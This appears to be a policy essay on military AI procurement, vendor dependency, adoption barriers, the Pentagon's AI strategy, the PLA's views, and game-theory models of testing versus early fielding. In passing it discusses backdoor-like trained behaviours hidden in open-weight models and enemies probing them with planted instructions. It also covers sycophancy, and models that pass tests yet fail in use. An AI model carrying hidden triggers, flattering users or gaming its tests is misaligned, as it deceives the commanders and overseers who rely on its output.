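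Whoever runs the computers for a hosted model can switch it off, and a contract only makes doing so expensive. Delivering the model's weights to the military removes that ability, but it does not guarantee future support, because the supplier could leave the delivered copy untouched and decline to sell the next version. On its face, the rule would not prevent such a refusal.

The White House also directs agencies to end contracts, including subcontracts, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though agencies can grant waivers for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum does not mention use policies, so it is less clear whether a limit that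 a company cannot technically enforce counts as a capability to "prevent use".

The memorandum also criticises "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". It gave agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt advanced models from several companies. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, described this as a hedge against any one supplier becoming a choke point. In the same article, Michael Horowitz asked how the United States would benefit from losing the technology of one of the leading AI companies.

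Having several suppliers protects well against one company's technical fault or bankruptcy, but less well against a dispute over terms, because they all face the same clause and several may object to the same use. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being named a security threat. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling increases uncertainty for contractors. If that uncertainty keeps companies from bidding, the Pentagon will have fewer suppliers to switch to.

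### What a replacement costs

A second supplier helps only if its model works inside the agent. Engineers may be able to connect the new model in a few days, but they wrote the agent's instructions to suit the old one. Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording instructions hurts some models much more than others, so instructions that work well with one model may work badly with its replacement. The new model also works from the old one's notes, including any mistakes in them.

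The test results no longer apply either. For the network agent, repeating the 299 trials would take another 75 days on one test network. Under a 180-day removal order, that leaves 105 days to choose the new model, rewrite the instructions, obtain a new security authorisation and train the staff. An army could keep a backup model ready, but testing both one after the other would take 150 days. If suppliers release new models every four months, at least one of the two would be out of date before the tests ended.

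Operators lose part of their experience too. The watch officer from the earlier example is right 80% of the time alone, and has learned to follow the agent on familiar traffic and ignore it on traffic from a newly attached unit. If a better model with different strengths arrives, part of what the officer has learned may no longer apply.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Right on familiar traffic | 90% | 75% |
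| Right on the new unit's traffic | 50% | 95% |
| Average accuracy of the model | 70% | 85% |
| Officer with the old habit | 85% | 77.5% |
| Officer who has relearned when to follow the agent | – | 87.5% |

When there is an equal amount of each kind of traffic, the officer at first makes worse decisions with the better model than with no agent. The officer benefits from the model only after learning where it fails. A unit that changes models during a campaign has to learn this from real attacks, unless it has already done so in exercises with the new model.

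### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. An army can keep its copy for years, run it without an outside connection, and retrain it to remove refusals that interfere with its work. The developer cannot withdraw or change that copy. NSPM-11 encourages agencies to adapt open-source AI as well as commercial products. A supplier can also give up remote control without publishing its model's weights, as with Claude Gov, but a customer that loses the contract may lose the right to use its copy.

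In return, the army takes over much of the supplier's work. It needs computers to run the model and engineers to retrain it and fix its flaws. The enemy can also download the same model and test thousands of planted instructions on it without being detected. Retraining may block some of these attacks, but others could still work on the army's version.

A military that has a model's weights still cannot detect every behaviour the developer trained into them. For the US military, this is especially concerning when the model comes from a rival country such as China. Running a Chinese model on a closed network would prevent its developer from collecting data or switching it off, but the model could still have a trained behaviour that appears only on rare inputs. A Chinese developer has a more obvious reason to plant one than an American supplier in a contract dispute. Excluding these models from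 military agents is therefore reasonable, even without a known case of sabotage. A ban also has to cover subcontractors, since a small firm could, without the army knowing, build such a model into a tool that summarises logs. Requiring every supplier to list the models in its product would make the ban easier to enforce.

An open-weight model from a trusted developer could serve as a fallback even if it is weaker than the main one. If the network agent's usual model became unavailable, the fallback could read logs and report suspicious transfers to the watch officer, but it would not have permission to block anything. It would need its own trials, but its weights would change only when the army chose.

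## Competition over deployment rather than capability

An army that keeps a weaker model as a fallback trades some capability for reliability. One school of thought about military competition considers this a good trade, because it holds that the advantage goes to the force that gets AI into most of its units and learns to use it, even if a rival has a better model. Kane and Chaudhry write that competition depends more on how broadly a military integrates a capability than on who fields the most advanced system first.

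Steckler traces the idea to two political scientists. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, developed "adoption-capacity theory", in which the speed of adoption depends on money and on how much an organisation must change to use a technology at scale. An army can buy a thousand drones in a year but may need much longer to retrain officers and decide who commands the drones. Jeffrey Ding argues that a state gains a transformative advantage by spreading a technology, and calls it an "innovation fallacy" to look only at who invents it. The LUCAS attack drone, which was fielded quickly, fits Ding's argument because its American maker copied an Iranian design, the Shahed.

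### Eight barriers to adoption

Steckler applies these theories to autonomous drones in the US military and finds eight kinds of barrier. The last column of the table gives Steckler's view of how a total war with an equal opponent would affect each barrier.

| Barrier | Example | In a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The Navy captures only a tiny share of the data its warships produce | Money and talent help, but perhaps not with the hardest problems |
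| Cultural inertia | In 2016 the head of the Army's aviation centre dismissed calls for more drones | Persists at first, then gives way |
| Bureaucratic processes | Replicator promised thousands of drones by August 2025 and delivered hundreds | Speed up |
| Political obstacles | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old surveillance drone | Fall among the first |
| Industrial limits | One manufacturer puts the cost of building drones in America at 100 times that of rivals using Chinese parts | Output grows, but scarce parts and high wages remain |
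| Testing | The Fire Scout helicopter's six years between first flight and clearance | Speeds up, above some minimum standard |
| Integration | Ukraine got its first F-16s 15 months after the US agreed to send them, and needed months more to use them well | Remains complex |
| Oversight | Pilots waited five minutes for permission to fire in early-2000s Iraq, and up to an hour in late-2010s Afghanistan | People probably still approve the use of force |

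The barriers overlap, as Replicator shows. The programme didn't have its own budget line, so it had to use the armed services' money and existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and two offices then managed the Switchblade, one for the aircraft and one for its munition.

Removing a single barrier may therefore achieve little. If a programme has an independent 90% chance of getting past each of the eight barriers, its chance of getting past all of them is 43%. Removing one barrier raises that only to 48%.

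War does not reliably fix problems with deployment. The United States had two years to prepare before it entered the Second World War, yet it rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete and lost more of the planes to engine trouble than to enemy fire. Steckler concludes that what an army has built, tested and integrated before a war will matter far more than what it improvises during one.

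The study draws on Steckler's Army service and on interviews, so it explains well how programmes stall. It does not measure how much each barrier slows programmes, or compare the US military with one that lacks these barriers. Steckler wants to keep two of them, testing and oversight, but modernise them.

### Could a better model make up for slow adoption?

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has compared AI's effect on warfare to that of nuclear weapons. A few nuclear bombs changed strategy even though not every battalion had them. If AI is similar, a large enough lead in capability could outweigh slow adoption.

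As a rough illustration, suppose one army's excellent model increases a unit's output by 60%, but only 10% of its units use it, raising the army's total output by 6%. A rival whose mediocre model adds 20% in half of its units gains 10%. To match that gain without wider adoption, the first army would need a model that doubles a unit's output.

A more capable model may bring little advantage where people or other equipment set the pace. If analysing a target takes ten minutes and getting permission to strike takes an hour, a model that does the analysis instantly shortens the process by only a seventh. A lead in capability may also be brief. If rivals need six months to match a model and the army needs two years to deploy it to all its units, most units will get it after the lead has gone.

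The calculation fails for tasks that a small team can do for the whole force, such as cyberattacks and codebreaking. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardened test network in all 12 runs, and a dozen specialists with a similar model might do serious damage to an enemy that has AI in every battalion. A very capable model could also speed up its own adoption by writing translation software or training its users, but it could not fix a shortage of batteries.

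American policy on chips is based on the assumption that capability matters too, since denying China better chips would do little if only adoption counted. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines thousands of requests for proposals from China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). It warns that relaxing export controls would help the PLA, which is seeking advanced US-designed chips.

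The deployment thesis is therefore most convincing for work that thousands of units do every day, such as logistics, surveillance and flying small drones. The capability view may well be right for cyber attack. Nobody has measured either effect in a war between equally matched militaries.

Wide deployment does not guarantee victory either. The US military used AI to strike Iran at great speed and scale, but Steckler writes that this has not brought strategic success, and compares the number of targets to the number of bombs dropped on Vietnam.

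### The Pentagon's 30-day target

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the Pentagon's AI strategy on 9 January 2026. In it, the Department of War (2026) calls military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" and concludes that "speed wins". The department wants the newest commercial models deployed within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law, including those for testing and certification.

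Seven "pace-setting projects", including Agent Network and the GenAI.mil portal, are meant to serve as examples. Every service and command had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own that would follow them. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) treats this forced copying as central to the plan, because the department has usually failed at adopting technology rather than inventing it. The institute also wants each project to provide reusable interfaces and security paperwork, without which it would remain only an impressive demonstration.

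The strategy set an early July deadline for the first demonstrations. The department announced the launch of Agent Network in June, but Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the department had missed the deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status.

The 30-day target is also far too short for the work required. Even on three test networks, the network agent's trials would take 25 of the 30 days, leaving five for grading, security checks and training. Security authorisation alone can take 12 to 18 months, and Kane and Chaudhry cite a mid-2026 survey in which no department decision-maker reported getting authorisation in under six months. They propose making provisional security approval the default for models that change often, but keeping a separate, independent test of whether the model does its job.

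The department plans to judge its projects by deployment speed, usage and effect on missions. The first two are much easier to measure than the third. The department also threatens to review the budgets of exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI, which gives commanders a reason to include an agent whether or not it helps, as happened with the Shadow. The Foreign Policy Research Institute proposes measuring rollback time, or how fast a unit can return to an earlier version, which would reward units for noticing a bad update.

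The strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend, but the strategy does not define the word. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* interprets the word in the researchers' sense and reports that the US Navy's own AI strategy repeats the trade-off. The Navy wants agents that run on warships even when jamming cuts their communications and nobody ashore could correct them. The trade-off is reasonable for a tool that drafts memos, but the quoted sentence makes no exception for agents whose mistakes are hard to see or reverse.

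### A command for drones

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command addresses another part of the problem, which is that every service runs its own drone programmes. A 30 November memo obtained by Vincent sets out the timetable. The Pentagon intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command in initial operation by 1 October. The services were to receive directions on career fields for robotics by 4 December. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own component.

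A new unified command needs authorisation from Congress. The memo says that if Congress does not act, the secretary can delegate the powers he already has.

Horowitz's theory suggests that a separate command might help because officers who specialise in drones would have a career that does not depend on commanders of helicopters or tanks. One headquarters could also avoid the split responsibilities that slowed Replicator. But central control does not guarantee that a programme will avoid delays or cost growth. A single office has run the F-35 fighter programme for three services since 2001, with more than a decade of delays and $250 billion in cost growth. A separate command could also move drones away from the units that need them, as the Army did when it transferred the Shadow from the infantry to aviation units.

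### What China is buying, and what its officers doubt

The Foreign Policy Research Institute describes China's military AI effort as an "adoption contest" that Beijing has organised itself to win. Under its military-civil fusion policy, the state directs universities, laboratories and private firms toward military needs. The institute cites a CSET study of 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024, which found that state-owned companies dominated but many smaller suppliers also won work. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes one request for a system that commands groups of unmanned vehicles with the help of DeepSeek, a Chinese language model.

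These documents show what the PLA wants and whom it pays, but they are weak evidence of what its units can use. A China Aerospace Studies Institute report on Chinese drones, quoted by FlightGlobal, cautions that integration and readiness may not keep pace with technical innovation. Recorded Future (2025) likewise found it unclear how far the PLA would build generative AI into its intelligence work. So the claim that China spreads military AI faster than the United States remains unproven.

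Chinese military writers express many of the same doubts about reliability as Western ones. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 publications, found that the PLA sees integration as the key to its plans and that many of its decision-makers have begun to recognise major obstacles. In January 2025 the official newspaper PLA Daily favoured a model in which humans plan and AI executes, partly to guard against errors that nobody can trace inside a "black box" (*Chinese military afraid of AI missteps*, The Week, 2025). More recently, PLA Daily called AI sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, a "severe threat" to command decisions, and expected more miscalculations as generative AI spreads through headquarters (Liu, *China’s military warned against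 ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*).

Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched PLA Daily for such themes from 2018 to mid-2026.

| Theme in PLA Daily | Articles in 2018 | Articles in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any mention of AI or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 |
| The human commander keeps the final decision | 45 | 153 |
| AI and the quality of its data | 9 | 77 |

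Concern about data grew fastest, and another 71 articles raised it in the first half of 2026. Some warn that a model trained on skewed data may fire at secondary targets, or that narrow training produces a "high score, low ability" system that passes its tests but fails in use.

Lim sees a danger that does not appear in the newspaper. President Xi Jinping's purges have removed five of the seven members of China's top military commission, and frightened officers have a reason to exaggerate their units' readiness. Decision-support software trained on their reports will repeat the exaggeration and make it look precise. Software that works from radar or camera data is much less exposed to this problem. The argument is plausible, but Lim's keyword counts from an official newspaper show only what the PLA is willing to print, not what officers believe or how well their systems work.

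### Does competition lower standards?

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, warned in *Technology Roulette* (2018) that superior technology does not by itself make a country secure. When many militaries field complex systems quickly, they can lose control of events through accidents, sabotage and unforeseen interactions, and one country's failure can harm the others. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the original Directive 3000.09, argued in *Killer Apps* (2019) that the real danger of an AI race is that fear of falling behind leads each side to compromise on safety by cutting testing short.

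The usual reply is that armed forces want weapons that work. Horowitz trusts them to insist on reliability, and the Apache units that left their Shadow drones at home support this view. Kane and Chaudhry expect operators to bypass a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified, which would keep a rushed agent from spreading through the force. Steckler thinks no commander, even in a total war, would field equipment that put friendly troops at unacceptable risk.

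Self-interest protects standards only if the people who would suffer from a failure can see it coming and refuse the system. Marines in Vietnam wanted a weapon that worked, but other people chose their rifle. They had to rely on the M16, which the military had fielded quickly and which was highly prone to failure.

It protects outsiders even less. Kane and Chaudhry cite an investigation by +972 Magazine into Lavender, an Israeli system that marked some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers put its error rate at 10%, which would mean it wrongly marked about 3,700 people, and reviewers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each decision. The Israeli military disputes parts of this account. If the account is broadly right, the army knowingly accepted an error rate it would hardly have tolerated in a system that threatened its own soldiers.

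### An illustrative fielding game

A small game with invented numbers shows when each side of this argument is right. Two rivals each have a new agent, and each can finish testing it or field it early. If only one side fields early, it gains 3 points and the other loses 3. If both field early, neither gains an advantage. A side that fields early also loses 2 points on average because of failures that testing would have prevented.

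| | B finishes testing | B fields early |
|---|---|---|
| A finishes testing | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −3, B: 1 |
| A fields early | A: 1, B: −3 | A: −2, B: −2 |

If B tests, A gets 1 by fielding early and 0 by testing. If B fields early, A gets −2 by doing the same and −3 by testing. A therefore fields early whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Both end up in the trap Scharre describes, getting −2 each when they would get 0 if both finished testing.

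If each side instead loses 4 points from its own failures, fielding early gives A −1 against a rival that tests and −4 against one that does not, while testing gives A 0 and −3. Both sides then test out of self-interest, without any agreement. The same holds whenever a side loses more from its own failures than the edge is worth.

The game a government faces depends on the harm its decision-makers count. If failures subtract 4 points but half of the harm falls on civilians or allies, a government that counts only the harm to itself faces the first game again. A government that has cut its testing office may also underestimate how often the agent fails.

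The deployment thesis affects the value of the edge gained by fielding early. If operators distrust an untested agent and most units leave it unused, that edge may be worth only 1 point, less than the original loss of 2. Fielding early is then no longer worthwhile, so an army that believes its own arguments about adoption has a selfish reason to test.

### When two weeks of testing is enough

The game assumes that both sides would rather test for longer, but Ukraine often would not. Its approvals can take as little as two weeks, which makes sense for the cheap, piloted drones it mostly uses.

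Most of these drones cost less than $1,000, and a Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, sells AI guidance modules for $300 each. If an update fails on the first 100 drones, the loss is under $100,000 and about 1% of the roughly 9,000 drones Ukraine uses each day. The pilot sees the failure at once and can go back to the old version. Meanwhile, every month of further testing leaves soldiers without a tool they may need to survive.

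The same reasoning does not apply to an uncrewed fighter, which is too expensive to throw away, or to a weapon that chooses its own targets, which has no pilot to notice a mistake. Steckler writes that Ukraine has not adopted fully autonomous systems at scale because people still outperform them and failures would have worse consequences.

Command software is a harder case because a bad update may mislead many units at once, even if engineers withdraw it quickly. Kreps describes how developers updated Delta, Ukraine's system for combining drone, satellite and sensor data, within days while units were using it in combat. Quick replacement doesn't help when nobody notices the harm. Ukrainian soldiers coordinated through Telegram because it was free and easy to use, until the government banned the app from official devices in 2024, warning that Russian forces could use it to track movements.

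### Does talk of a race create one?

Some critics object to the word "race". Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race can push countries to cut corners on safety even if no race is under way. Scharre wrote in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race, though competition could still lower safety standards. The Pentagon's strategy uses both "race" and "AI arms race".

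Changing the payoffs in the fielding game makes the critics' point precise. Suppose a side gains only 1 point for being first, still loses 3 for being second, and loses 2 from early failures. Each side then does best by doing what it expects the other to do. If the rival tests, fielding early now gives 1 − 2 = −1, so testing is better. If the rival fields early, testing gives −3 and fielding early gives −2, so fielding early is better.

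If *q* is the chance that the rival fields early, the average payoff is −3*q* for testing and −1 − *q* for fielding early. These are equal when *q* is one half, so a government will test if it puts the chance at 40% but field early if it puts it at 60%. Speeches and strategies that raise the estimate from 40% to 60% can therefore create the race they describe, especially since the rival reads them too.

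Softer language would not help if the rival is in fact rushing, because a side that tests on the basis of a mistaken 40% estimate loses 3 points instead of 2. It is unclear from public evidence whether the Pentagon's language overstates what China is doing. China is clearly buying a great deal of military AI, but nobody has shown how quickly its units field it or how much they test first. The Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* promises to "extend our lead". A country that is ahead has more time to test than one that is behind, so the lead the department claims is a reason for less haste.

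### Shared rules and where they stand

The most formal attempt at common rules is the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, which made little progress in 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by the end of the year. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported in September that American and Russian opposition had put this in question. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries proposed starting negotiations anyway at a conference in November.

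The talks take place under a convention that 128 countries have ratified and that works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reported from Geneva that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". On 21 November the countries agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives 2028 as the new target. The UN's disarmament chief called the agreement a significant achievement, while campaigners saw two more years of delay. Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover planning agents such as Agent Network.

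The REAIM summits, on responsible AI in the military domain, cover more kinds of system but produce only voluntary commitments. The United States endorsed the "blueprint for action" from the 2024 summit in Seoul, but China did not. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration, but the United States and China did not.

Shared test standards are a more modest proposal. Allies could agree that a targeting agent must pass a set number of trials under jamming, which would help them accept one another's results. Between rivals, standards would help most by letting each side see that the other is testing. If the first fielding game repeats, a side that fields early gains 1 point once, then gets −2 in every later round if its rival does the same. That gives each side a good reason to keep testing, but only if its rival can tell whether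 it is testing. Armies can use satellites to count a rival's missile silos but not its test runs, and no army will show an enemy results that reveal its agents' weaknesses.

Incident reporting requires less disclosure. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Horowitz and Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 accord in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft at sea. If an uncrewed boat rammed a foreign vessel, its owner could explain through an agreed channel that the software had failed, without handing over the software. A government could also use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as a malfunction, so the other side would want supporting evidence, such as the boat's logs. The agreement would not cover mistakes that a staff agent makes inside its own headquarters,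 which no foreign observer sees, but two rivals could sign it without waiting for 128 countries to agree.
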